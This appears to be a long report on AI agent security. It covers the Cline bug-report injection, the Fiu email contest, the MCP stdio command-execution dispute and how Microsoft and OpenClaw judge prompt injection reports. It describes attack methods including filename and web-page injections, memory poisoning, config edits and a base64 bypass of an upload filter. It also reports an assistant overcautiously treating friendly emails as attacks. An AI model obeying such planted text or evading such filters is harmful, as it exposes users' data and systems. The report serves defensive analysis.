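### Damage the trifecta does not cover

The trifecta identifies agents that can be tricked into leaking private data, but an agent with no private data can still delete files or run an attacker's program. In early 2026 the developers of Cline, a coding agent, were using Claude Code to sort incoming bug reports. As Willison recounts, Adnan Khan found that the title of a bug report could get Claude to install an attacker's package. The sorting job held none of the important secrets, but it shared a store of saved files with the nightly job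 that published new versions of Cline. An attacker could plant code there and steal the publishing credentials when the nightly job loaded it. Cline's developers didn't deal with Khan's report promptly, and an anonymous attacker published a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw but did nothing worse.

Meta proposed a broader test in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The third property is broader than Willison's third capability, which covers only sending data out. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete customer records would fail Meta's test even if it couldn't send anything out. If a task needs all three, Meta wants the agent supervised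 by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

The sorting job in the Cline case also satisfies this rule when taken alone. It read untrusted text and could change files but had no important secrets of its own, so it had only two of the three properties. The danger came from the store it shared with another job.

A commenter in an online discussion of Willison's talks suggested a stricter rule. If an agent reads text that an outsider partly controls, its owner should assume that the outsider controls the agent, and should let it do only what both the owner and the outsider are allowed to do. An agent reading an anonymous support ticket, for example, could do only what an anonymous visitor may do. Willison agreed. The rule covers deletion as well as theft, but it would forbid much of what people want from agents.

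A reader of Willison's argument on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI systems more capable than humans, also objected to the word "lethal", saying the trifecta "isn't lethal at all". The reader found it a little disturbing that someone could use the word that way, as though they had never thought about the risks of artificial general intelligence. The person who had shared the argument agreed that the word might be too strong but said that people often use it loosely.

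The commenter's worst case differed from those of developers and security researchers. Someone who fears that AI could kill everyone would barely count a stolen cloud key as damage. The commenter also hoped that prompt injections would help the public see how unreliable AI behaviour is, so a small theft would be useful as a warning.

### Why developers keep all three

One of the main developers of GitHub's connector for agents, speaking personally, replied to Willison that his trifecta "directly overlaps with the trifecta of utility". Someone working on private code may want the agent to search a public software library's bug reports for a known fault, but anyone could have written those reports. If the agent isn't allowed to read them, that person has to search by hand. The GitHub developer wasn't sure that everyone should do that extra work to avoid a possible attack.

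The same developer responded to the danger by narrowing the agent's access. GitHub's own coding agent, which works largely unattended, uses the connector in read-only mode with a token for a single repository. In a code editor, where the user approves every write, the developer was comfortable with a broader token. That arrangement depends on users reading the approval prompts, and Anthropic's tester study gives little reason to expect that they will.

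Willison had reached a similar compromise. He said in the discussion that he had begun running coding agents without approvals because it was so much more productive. He was trying to keep them in a fresh container, with source code he wouldn't mind losing and credentials with a low spending limit, such as $25. Most of his code is open source, so a thief would gain little by copying it. He admitted that protecting code gets a lot harder when it is worth stealing, as it is at most companies.

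OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests. Willison liked it because it blocks requests using fixed rules instead of relying on an AI to judge what is suspicious. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said the mode was "not meant for everyone", since it disables some functions, and recommended it to people whose position or data puts them at higher risk. Willison concluded that ChatGPT does not robustly protect against a determined attacker by default. Stuckey seems to assume that most people will never face one.

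Another participant argued that businesses already accept that employees fall for deceptive emails, and would accept the same of agents. Willison was confident that most businesses did not yet understand the risk, because they seemed surprised when he explained it. The other participant agreed, but thought businesses would go ahead anyway, as they do with many risks they don't understand. On that view, only a large loss would change anyone's behaviour, and practitioners could point out that nobody had recorded one.

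### The Challenger comparison

Willison (2025) worried about whether anyone would care about prompt injection if it never caused headline-grabbing economic harm. He raised the question in a post introducing Rehberger's December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, and gave the post the same title. Rehberger argued that vendors were treating the output of unpredictable models as if it were reliable. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, he argued, companies gradually lower their guard or drop human oversight, and come to mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

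The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had been finding damaged rings after some flights since 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. They analysed the damage, decided that enough margin remained, and classed it as an acceptable risk. They then treated similar damage on a later flight as normal. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the advice.

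Willison summarises the idea as organisations getting away with ignoring safety protocols. Vaughan, however, found that people had largely followed the procedures. They weren't deviating by their own standards, because those standards had shifted. If things go wrong with agents in the same way, checking whether a company obeys its own rules won't reveal the problem. Finding it requires asking whether the rules have loosened, and on what evidence.

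Anthropic's switch from comparing auto mode with a careful reviewer to comparing it with the average user is a fair test case for this. The new standard is easier to meet, but Anthropic published its evidence for it. NASA's engineers also had analyses, so having data isn't enough to settle the matter.

The equivalent of a damaged O-ring is also harder to identify for an agent. Engineers could take a booster apart after a flight and measure how far a ring had burned, but a record of an agent ignoring a hidden instruction doesn't show whether it would ignore the same instruction every time. The closest match is an attack that succeeds but does little harm, like the one on Cline, where the attacker could have sent malicious code to Cline's users but instead sent them an unwanted program.

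Forever Security reported another possible warning sign in October 2026. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes how the company found a file in a customer's Downloads folder that instructed coding agents to install a known malicious package. The company says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but could not establish how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code. Those tests show that the attack can work, but only the file on the customer's machine suggests that someone was trying it outside a laboratory.

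The comparison is flawed in two ways. Criminals, unlike cold weather, can choose their targets, and they may ignore agents until the agents hold something worth taking, so years without a disaster could make people too confident. Vendors also replace their models every few months, while the design of the O-ring joint stayed largely the same. A trick that worked on last year's model may fail on this year's, so a long list of old attacks can make the present danger look greater than it is.

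### What a quiet year is worth

The absence of losses is evidence, and a simple calculation shows roughly how much. Someone might start out thinking two views equally likely, one that puts the chance of a headline disaster at 50% a year and another that puts it at 5%. After one year without a disaster, the probability that the more alarming view is right falls from 50% to about 34%. After a second, it falls to about 22%. These numbers are invented, but any similar pair would justify a sceptic in feeling some confidence after two years without a disaster, though not certainty.

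The calculation assumes that any disaster would become public. If investigators publicly traced only half of such disasters to an agent, one year without a reported case would leave the alarming view with a probability of about 43%. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a theft, and stolen credentials don't show how the thief got them.

The shuttle's record suggests that one way to tell justified confidence from complacency is to check whether past successes happened under similar conditions. On the eve of the launch, the engineers argued mainly from flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the flights and found damage on all four with ring temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. The undamaged flights had all been in warmer weather,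 so they did not show that Challenger could launch safely in the cold.

A year of ordinary work with a coding agent mostly shows how it behaves when nobody is attacking it. Serious attempts to break the agent, in conditions at least as bad as those it will face, are a better basis for confidence. It also helps to decide beforehand what result would make one stop using the agent, because afterwards it's tempting to call any result acceptable.

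### Six thousand emails to one assistant

Fernando Irarrázaval's email contest, hackmyclaw.com, tested an agent against attacks of that kind. In February 2026 he gave an assistant named Fiu an email address and posted it on Hacker News. Fiu ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, and about fifteen lines of instructions told it never to reveal a file of secrets. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, reports that Fiu received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. Some pretended to be audits or emergencies, and one claimed to come from Fiu's future self. Fiu had not leaked the secrets by then, or by June, when it had received 6,000 emails.

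Fiu had the whole trifecta because it could read the secrets, read strangers' emails, and send mail, although its instructions required approval before sending. In June 2025 Willison had written that there was "a very good chance" that a model would follow instructions on a web page to email someone private data. For a leading model facing direct attempts like these, that estimate was too high by early 2026.

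Readers on Hacker News pointed out that Fiu saw many emails at once, so the clumsy attacks may have alerted it to the subtle ones. Irarrázaval agreed that this affected the exercise. Around the 500th email, Fiu noted in its memory that the volume pointed to a coordinated security exercise. It also began skipping messages after a few hundred attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. One reader noticed that Fiu had started labelling apparently friendly greetings as possible attacks. Others said that an assistant that distrusts everybody is easy to keep safe, and asked whether Fiu could still do anything useful.

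The attackers also got almost no feedback. Irarrázaval had planned for Fiu to reply to them, but the volume of mail made that too expensive. He thought a patient attacker with twenty exchanges would be more dangerous than someone sending twenty variations at once. He also suspected that the model's strength explained the result. A reader who ran OpenClaw on another model, Kimi K2.5, reported that it revealed secrets without being attacked, because it lost track of whom it was talking to.

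Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, said the result matched what he had been seeing, but he still advised against relying on a model's training where the damage would be irreversible. By the rule of three, even 6,000 independent failed attempts would be compatible with a success rate of one in 2,000, and Fiu's emails were far from independent.

### Whether the disaster had happened by December 2026

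The description of *Screaming in the Cloud* (2025), a podcast Willison shared in August 2025, mentions his prediction of a major breach within six months. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security by January 2027. He said that he and many others were running agents with almost unlimited power over their machines, and that each time nothing broke, he felt it was fine. The worst version he could imagine was a worm, a prompt injection that infects a developer's computer and adds itself to the software packages the developer can publish. He admitted that he made a similar prediction every six months and that it kept failing to come true.

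By November Willison seems to have counted this prediction as failed too, although the year he had allowed still had several weeks to run. In *Lenny's Podcast* (2026), he links to an episode recorded on 16 November and provides an index, made with Claude's help, that includes the entry "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen: prompt injection". A separate entry covers OpenAI's agents accidentally hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, so he apparently doesn't count that summer's accidents, which involved no attacker.

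The closest candidate appears in a September 2026 report by the security company Mandiant. According to *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026), published by The Hacker News (a news site unrelated to the forum Hacker News), an attacker took over a developer's session with an AI coding assistant at an unnamed software company. The assistant recommended software that the attacker had poisoned, and someone accepted the recommendation. The attacker stole access tokens and released a worm called Shai-Hulud, which spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories and stole secrets and product source code. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's official packages, which infected a second employee who installed it.

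Much of this, including the worm and the poisoned package, resembles Willison's worst version. But Mandiant's published account does not explain how the attacker took over the session. If the assistant followed instructions planted in something it read, security researchers could fairly call the case a small version of the predicted disaster. If the attacker got in with a stolen password, practitioners could call it an ordinary break-in at a company that happened to use an agent.

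Other cases fall further short. In June 2026 Willison wrote about hackers who took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link them to a new email address. The victims were real, but the hackers hid no instructions, and he thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December the Chinese cloud company promised to stop sending agents prompts that sought data from users' machines, which it had been doing to combat abuse. This was prompt injection by a large company against real users, but it caused no known large loss.

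Whether the disaster has come depends on what counts as one, and neither side defined the term beforehand. Willison's remarks suggest a prompt injection that makes headlines and causes real economic harm. No publicly known case clearly met that description by early December 2026. The comparison with Challenger implies an even stricter standard, since NASA grounded its shuttles for more than two and a half years after the accident, whereas Anthropic was extending auto mode to more of its products in October 2026. A practitioner would probably also want a published investigation showing that the agent itself made the attack possible. If any serious theft in which an attacker used a coding agent is enough, Mandiant's report already describes one.

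## The Model Context Protocol: a critical flaw or expected behaviour

Many people connect their agents to private data and outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard created by Anthropic. In April 2026 the security company OX Security announced a "critical, systemic vulnerability" at the core of MCP. According to its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, the flaw left systems open to complete takeover. OX Security had told Anthropic about it in January, and Anthropic had answered that the behaviour was expected.

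### Why a local connection starts a program

A language model can't open a file or query a database by itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives programs a common way to offer such functions to an agent. The product a person uses, such as a code editor, contains an MCP client. Each tool has an MCP server, a program that lists the tool's functions and carries out requests. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports that Anthropic still maintains the reference software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that other developers build on.

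A server can run on a remote computer or on the user's own machine. Local servers usually communicate through stdio (standard input and output), the channels that programs on one computer use to pass text to each other. A program sets up these channels when it starts another program, so the client has to start the server itself. The benefit is that the server doesn't have to listen on a network port that other programs might reach.

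For the weather task, a developer could install a forecast server and add an entry to a configuration file that names the program to run and its options. The client would then run that program with the developer's own privileges. The security company Cantina traced this through the code of the Python and TypeScript SDKs, which pass the configured command to the operating system. The SDK detects whether the program is an MCP server only by trying to connect to it, so if the command does something else, the client reports a failed connection after the command has already run.

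None of this is a problem as long as the developer writes the entry, but a stranger who can write it can choose what runs on the machine.

### From a private report to twelve CVEs

OX Security began its research in November 2025. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the work started with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent with a feature for adding custom stdio servers. The researchers found a vulnerability in that feature and concluded that the cause was in MCP itself.

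OX Security's researchers contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that supports them. The post quotes Anthropic as replying that stdio servers explicitly work this way and that "this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that most of what is publicly known about Anthropic's reply comes from OX Security, and that the only word Anthropic has said on the record is "expected".

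Nine days after the first contact, Anthropic changed its security guidance to say that stdio adapters should be used with caution. VentureBeat quotes the researchers as saying that the change "didn't fix anything". The change may still have strengthened Anthropic's formal position, because the CVE rules allow an authority to decline a report about a well-documented default. OX Security told Anthropic that it planned to publish, Anthropic did not object, and the report came out on 15 April.

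The company had also sent more than thirty reports to the makers of affected products. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve CVE identifiers from this work, ten rated critical and two high. All twelve are for products built on MCP, not for the protocol or its SDKs. By May, LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT and Flowise had shipped fixes, while others had not confirmed any.

Thirteen named projects, including Anthropic, LangChain, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, rejected the reports. Some vendors replied that their product deliberately lets users run code. Others said that developers who use their code are responsible for its safety. A third group pointed to their sandboxes. OX Security accepted that a sandbox protects other users' data, but said an intruder could still use the computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

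### What the headline numbers count

The figure of 150 million is the combined downloads of several packages. flyingpenguin gives 73 million for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, which makes 152 million. This is not a count of people or installations, because a company's automated builds may download the same package many times a day. Some installations may also be counted twice, since installing a package that depends on the SDK can download the SDK as well. The total shows that the code for starting programs is very widespread, but it includes downloads by developers who write every configuration entry themselves and give no stranger access to the configuration.

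The figure of more than 7,000 comes from the 7,374 servers that the researchers found on Shodan, a search engine for systems connected to the public internet. A stdio connection isn't visible from outside, so these were presumably web applications able to start stdio servers. This figure is better evidence of danger than a download count because outsiders can reach these machines, though some may require a login, run in a sandbox or hold nothing worth stealing. OX Security itself claims to have run commands on six live platforms, whereas flyingpenguin writes that the researchers took over thousands of public servers.

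VentureBeat reports that the figure of 200,000 is an extrapolation. It implies about 26 unseen vulnerable installations for every one the scan found, a ratio OX Security doesn't explain in its announcement. Many installations may well be behind company firewalls, but an outsider can't reach those directly, so they are in less danger than the ones on Shodan.

The researchers wrote "up to 200,000" servers, but others soon dropped the "up to". In *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, bdtechtalks wrote "more than 200,000 public servers potentially exposed". VentureBeat explained the extrapolation near the top of its article, but ended by saying that OX had "documented 200,000 servers".

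According to Cantina, an attack needs a product that starts configured commands, a route for untrusted text to reach the configuration, and enough privileges on the machine to do harm. The download figure covers only the first condition. The scan adds partial information about the second, and neither figure measures the third. To estimate how many people are at risk, researchers would have to sample the 7,374 servers, ask their owners for permission, and check how many a stranger could take over and what those servers held.

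Such checking can reduce a count considerably. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes an AI-powered search of more than 19,000 repositories containing MCP servers. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable, and the company estimated that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories contained one. Those flaws were in the servers' own code, so the rate doesn't apply to OX Security's count.

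The six successful break-ins are stronger evidence than any of the large totals, because they show that companies with paying customers had let outsiders run commands on their systems.

### The case for one change at the root

OX Security argues mainly that when a dozen separate products contain the same mistake, it is unrealistic to expect every future developer to avoid it. A change to the SDKs would reach all of them. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that so many repetitions turn a developer mistake into "a distributed failure mode".

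The researchers proposed several changes. One was "manifest-only" execution, which limits the user to complete commands defined beforehand. Another was a list of permitted programs. The mildest was a setting, with a name that made the danger obvious, that developers would have to switch on before the SDK would run arbitrary commands. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* illustrates this setting with a line of code. The researchers also wanted marketplaces to verify who had written each server.

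Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads the research team, told bdtechtalks that such a setting would keep MCP as useful as before. It would also help with AI-written code, because neither the model nor an inexperienced developer is likely to check what the SDK does underneath.

Flowise, a framework for building AI applications, provides the best evidence for this side. Its developers knew about the danger, so they allowed only certain programs and stripped out special characters. OX Security got past the filter in one step, because one of the permitted programs could be used to start another. Another product, Upsonic, had a similar filter with the same weakness. LangChain told the researchers that application developers must validate untrusted input, which the developers of Flowise and Upsonic had tried to do.

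Some developers of agent tools agreed. Flyingpenguin, whose author built a secure gateway for agents and promotes it in the same post, called the filter "a wet paper bag". In *Anthropic says MCP command execution is expected behavior*, Michael Saleme wrote of Anthropic's description of the design, "They're right. And that's the problem." MCPProxy (2026), from the makers of an MCP proxy, argued that somebody has to supply the safe defaults the specification lacks.

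### The case for leaving the protocol alone

Anthropic has not publicly explained its reasoning, but VentureBeat gives a fair version of it. Stdio is meant to launch a program that the machine's owner has chosen. Anyone who can edit the configuration already has permission to run programs there, so running one breaks no rule. On this view, the fault lies with a product that lets strangers edit the configuration.

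On this view, restricting the launch command would also achieve little. A developer of an agent product, commenting as FoxtrotMichael-1 under the Tom's Hardware article, pointed out that someone who publishes a malicious MCP server controls both the command and the program it starts. If the SDK accepted only harmless-looking commands, the attacker would move the malicious code into the program. Another reader asked why there were so many severe CVEs if MCP was working properly. FoxtrotMichael-1 replied that the CVEs were for the products, "and rightfully so".

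*If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) compares MCP with older developer tools. Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code, has since about 2015 read files that specify which program to start. Git runs scripts called hooks from a folder in each project. In 2024 a flaw in Git received a CVE with a score of 9.0 because a malicious project could write into that folder while being downloaded, but nobody treated the existence of hooks as the flaw. Ben Hirschberg, a co-founder of the security vendor ARMO, accepts that the affected products had real bugs and calls the report's title "a marketing choice".

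Another of Hirschberg's examples is npm, the JavaScript package manager, which can run a script when someone installs a package. The Shai-Hulud worm used such scripts in autumn 2025 to spread through more than 795 packages. The design is old and familiar, which is a reason not to single out Anthropic, but that doesn't make it safe to copy.

In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Abderrahmane Smimite also places the fault in the products that start servers. He checked the MCP server his team develops and found nothing to fix, because it never starts another server and has no field where an attacker could enter a command. He correctly points out that the server part of the Python SDK is not on the list of affected products, but the disputed code is in the client part.

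### Would the change have protected everyone?

OX Security claims that a fix at the root would have "instantly protected millions". Its own cases allow a rough test of that claim for the mildest proposal, the setting that developers must switch on:

| Case | How an outsider's command got in | Likely effect of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| LangFlow | A public settings page gave anyone a session token | Would have warned the developers, who might still have switched it on |
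| Flowise | A permitted program could start other programs | Little, since the developers already knew the danger |
| Letta AI | The server accepted stdio entries that its web page didn't offer | Would have blocked them if the developers had left it off |
| Windsurf | The agent read a hostile page and edited the configuration file | Little, since the editor has to run configured commands |
| Marketplaces | Nine of eleven published a harmless test entry | None against malicious code inside a server |

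So the setting would mostly help developers who had not realised that a configuration field could run programs. That would be worthwhile, and reviewers could easily search for a clearly named setting. But it would not have protected every product, and any developer whose product stopped working after the update would be tempted to switch it on without thinking.

A list of permitted programs in the SDK could fail just as Flowise's list did. Manifest-only execution would work better if the manifest set both the program and its options, and if neither strangers nor the agent could edit it. But products could then no longer let users add whatever servers they liked, which is part of the appeal of some of these products. Anthropic's side is therefore right that a complete fix would restrict what MCP can do, though that doesn't mean a partial fix would be useless.

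Hardly anyone disputes the mechanism. Cantina quotes notes from a meeting of the MCP maintainers on 31 March, two weeks before publication: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." The researchers would agree with that description, and both sides would agree that LangFlow should not let an anonymous visitor start programs on its server. They disagree about whether Anthropic, knowing that developers keep making this mistake, has a duty to make it harder to commit.

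### When the agent edits the configuration

The argument that whoever writes the configuration has permission to run programs is weakest in the Windsurf case, where the developer owned the machine but the agent changed the file on a stranger's instructions. Hirschberg thinks this part of the danger is new. Older tools were designed on the assumption that a person would look at a configuration file before anything ran, but an agent compromised by a prompt injection can write one in seconds. He would therefore strengthen the checks on all such files, not only MCP's.

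OX Security describes the Windsurf attack as needing no user interaction, but its technical account begins with the victim visiting the attacker's website and copying a prompt from it, so "no further interaction" would be more accurate. The other coding tools the researchers examined, including Cursor and Claude Code, asked the user to approve the edit, so their makers did not count the problem as a vulnerability. VentureBeat objects that approval means little if the request doesn't make clear that the edit will run a program. Most people in Anthropic's own tester study approved even clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that a clearer request would help only some users.

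### What the guidance required later in 2026

The MCP project kept the design and explained it more fully. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, as of July 2026, warns that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox". A malicious server can run any code once the client starts it, so the SDK doesn't try to defend the client against it. Injection bugs in the SDKs and escapes from a sandbox still count as vulnerabilities. Developers who run servers with reduced privileges have to enforce those limits themselves.

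The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says that stdio is "not inherently vulnerable", but sets rules for products that offer one-click installation of local servers. These products must show the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. The document only recommends running the server in a sandbox. Forkast, a news site, reported that the stdio design had not changed as the protocol approached its next release candidate.

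The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, describes the protocol's design as "flexible and underspecified". The agency asks for clearer specifications and for developers to build their products more carefully, but it doesn't say whether the SDKs should refuse arbitrary commands.

The one-click rule doesn't clearly cover an agent that edits the configuration file directly, as Windsurf's did. Cursor had closed a similar gap after an earlier report by stopping its agent from writing to such files without approval. Hirschberg suggests copying direnv, a tool that loads settings when a developer enters a project folder. Direnv ties each approval to the exact contents of the settings file, so any edit requires new approval. MCP clients could do the same without changing how stdio starts a program, although users would see another approval prompt.

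## Microsoft Copilot and OpenClaw: when a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability

Anthropic said the behaviour in the MCP dispute was expected. Microsoft and the volunteers behind OpenClaw give similar answers to many reports of prompt injection, but both have published the rules they apply, so outsiders can check the answers against them. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistants to companies and the public. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It first appeared in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot and spread quickly in early 2026.

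### Russell's four reports

Around the start of 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell published four problems in Copilot that Microsoft had declined to class as vulnerabilities. The security company TecnetOne groups two of them, direct and indirect prompt injection, because both exposed Copilot's system prompt, Microsoft's standing instructions to the model. The user types the injected instructions in a direct injection, while in an indirect one they come from something the assistant reads. Russell also ran commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses and bypassed Copilot's limits on the types of file users may upload.

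The upload trick attracted the most attention. Russell converted a forbidden file to base64, a plain-text encoding, and uploaded the text. Copilot could then rebuild the file inside the session and analyse it.

Microsoft judged the reports by its "bug bar", its published criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. It concluded that nothing had crossed a security boundary, that the effects stayed within the user's own session, and that nobody had gained data or privileges they weren't entitled to.

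Other researchers disagreed about whether this was right. One described a similar case, in which an invisible instruction in a Word document made Copilot behave erratically and crash. Others said that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, and that Russell had therefore found a known limitation. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, and concluded that Microsoft wasn't checking them properly.

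Russell's comparison suggests that Microsoft could block these inputs, but not that they endanger anyone. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, holds that exposing a system prompt matters only if the prompt contains sensitive data or enforces security rules, and TecnetOne mentions neither. Commands that a user runs in an isolated environment harm nobody else unless they escape it. The upload filter is harder to judge. If Microsoft blocks certain files to protect its own servers, Russell bypassed a protection, though the isolated environment may still protect them.

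Microsoft treats prompt injections as vulnerabilities when they leak data or trigger unintended actions, so calling the behavior a known limitation doesn't settle the dispute either. Microsoft reasons that people put text into a model's input to influence the output, so influence alone doesn't make an injection a vulnerability. It says Russell's demonstrations affected only Russell's own session.

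### A file name that Copilot obeyed

In 2025, the security company Tenable reported a case in which stolen data was not enough for a prompt injection to count as a vulnerability. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack on Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for programmers in the code editor VS Code. Tenable named a file with a request that any AI assistant read it and follow the instructions inside. Copilot Chat included the names of files in the folder in its prompt, so a user only had to type "hello" to trigger the attack. The assistant then read the file, ran a script beside it and sent the contents of another file to an outside website.

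Tenable sent out only a harmless system file. The attack didn't work every time, and some steps needed the user's approval. Tenable thought people approving actions quickly might agree without fully understanding them, which fits what Anthropic later found in its tester study.

In October 2025, Microsoft decided this was not a vulnerability. It cited Workspace Trust, a VS Code feature that prompts users to say whether they trust a folder's authors before it enables functions that can run code from the folder. According to Tenable, Microsoft referred specifically to a user who adds a malicious file by hand. Tenable had also described a more worrying route, in which the attacker puts the file in a project before the victim downloads it. Tenable reproduced the attack again later that month, and Microsoft passed the material to its engineers. But according to Tenable's notice, there will be no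 fix.

The decision makes sense if trusting a folder means accepting whatever its files might lead an assistant to do. Many developers probably don't understand the question that way, since someone can trust a project enough to work on its code without expecting a file name to act as a command. The flaws that Anthropic fixed in Claude Code's trust check could do harm before the user had agreed to anything, whereas Microsoft considered the user in Tenable's case to have agreed already.

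### Reports that Microsoft accepted

Microsoft did accept a report from Varonis Threat Labs, the research team of another security company, about an attack nicknamed Reprompt. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that clicking a single link could let an attacker hijack a session of Copilot Personal, the consumer version, without the victim typing a prompt or installing anything. The attacker's server then sent Copilot one question after another. These could include where the user lived or which files they had opened that day, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. HackingPassion, a personal blog, adds that closing Copilot didn't stop the theft, because the user's session remained active. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, about a week after Russell's disclosure.

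With Reprompt, an outside attacker could steal private data from someone who had only opened a link. Russell had not shown that an outsider could gain anything similar. Tenable had, but Microsoft held that the user had given the attacker access by trusting the folder.

Varonis reported another set of Copilot flaws, CoSnitch, in December 2025. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes one in which a web page planted instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when Copilot summarised the page. The instructions stayed there even after the user changed their password. Microsoft eventually addressed the problem, so it doesn't dismiss a flaw merely because the attack begins with an ordinary prompt injection.

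### What OpenClaw asks of a report

OpenClaw's maintainers don't make the models or run the software for their users, and they have no money to pay for reports. The project's security policy calls it "a labor of love" and suggests that people help by sending fixes.

The policy centers on the gateway, a program that receives messages from chat apps and passes them to the agent. The maintainers treat anyone who has logged in to a gateway or can edit OpenClaw's configuration files as a trusted operator of that gateway. If two people share a gateway and one can read the other's data, the maintainers regard that as expected. People who don't trust each other should run separate gateways. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* advises users to decide who can talk to the agent, then decide where it can act, and finally "assume the model can be manipulated" and limit the damage.

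A report must include eight items, including steps to reproduce the problem, a demonstrated impact and advice on fixing it. For the fastest handling, the maintainers also want the exact file, function and lines, a proof of concept that works on a current version, and an explanation of why none of the exclusions applies. They may close reports that don't meet these requirements, which they say they set because of the volume of findings from AI-powered scanners.

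The maintainers won't treat a report as a vulnerability if it depends on exposing OpenClaw to the public internet or on using it in ways the documentation advises against. They also exclude attacks that need write access to the agent's memory files, reports that a setting is unsafe when it is already marked "dangerous", and reports based only on commands running directly on the user's machine while the sandbox is off.

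A list of "common false-positive patterns" suggests what kinds of reports the maintainers were receiving. Some people reported that an agent's owner could tell it to save a conversation to the owner's own disk. Others reported missing signature checks in parts of a Discord connection that OpenClaw doesn't use, or flaws in files that didn't exist.

Such a list saves time, but a hurried maintainer could also use it to dismiss a real flaw that resembles an entry on it. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) count ten genuine advisories about OpenClaw accepting messages from Slack, Discord and other services without verifying where they came from.

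### How the wording on prompt injection changed

The shortest version of OpenClaw's policy, apparently the earliest, had three exclusions, including "Prompt injection attacks". In it, OpenClaw asked for a proof of concept only "if possible". By release 2026.2.22, the maintainers required all eight items but still excluded prompt injection in the same three words. OpenClaw also kept those words in another version that described several other exclusions in more detail.

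By 26 February, OpenClaw's documentation (2026) was more precise. The maintainers said they usually closed reports of "prompt-injection-only chains" unless the attack also got past a policy, a login or a sandbox. The security policy later adopted the same test.

Under the new wording, a report that hidden text can make the agent weaken its own protections can succeed. Previously, the maintainers could have closed it because it involved prompt injection. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45001* describes such a flaw, which could let a manipulated model permanently change protected settings, including those for the sandbox. In OpenClaw's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an advisory about configuration changes, the maintainers kept the severity at "high" even though only the owner could use the vulnerable function. They reasoned that the model acts with the owner's access but shouldn't be trusted as the owner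 is.

The maintainers' practice may have changed less than their written policy. The February data that Suwansathit and colleagues collected already included five advisories about the text a model reads. One route for an attack was the information attached to a Slack channel, which OpenClaw added to the model's standing instructions. So the maintainers seem to have accepted some prompt injection reports while their policy still excluded all such reports.

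Even the new test leaves out a case that many users would worry about. Suppose someone gives OpenClaw the weather task, and the forecast page contains a hidden instruction to read the cloud keys on the disk and send them to a stranger. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's own machine with the sandbox off and without approval prompts. The instruction has no boundary to get past, so the theft is out of scope. If the user had switched the sandbox on and the attack had escaped from it, the maintainers would count the escape as a vulnerability.

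Applied to the same events, the two sets of rules give different results:

| What happens | Microsoft | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text only changes the agent's answer | Not a vulnerability | Out of scope |
| Hidden text makes the agent send private data to a stranger | Vulnerability | Out of scope unless the attack gets past a boundary, such as a login or sandbox |
| Hidden text makes the agent change protected settings | Vulnerability, because the user didn't intend the action | Vulnerability |
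| A malicious file arrives in a folder the user has trusted | Not a vulnerability, in Tenable's case | Out of scope if the attacker needs write access to trusted files |

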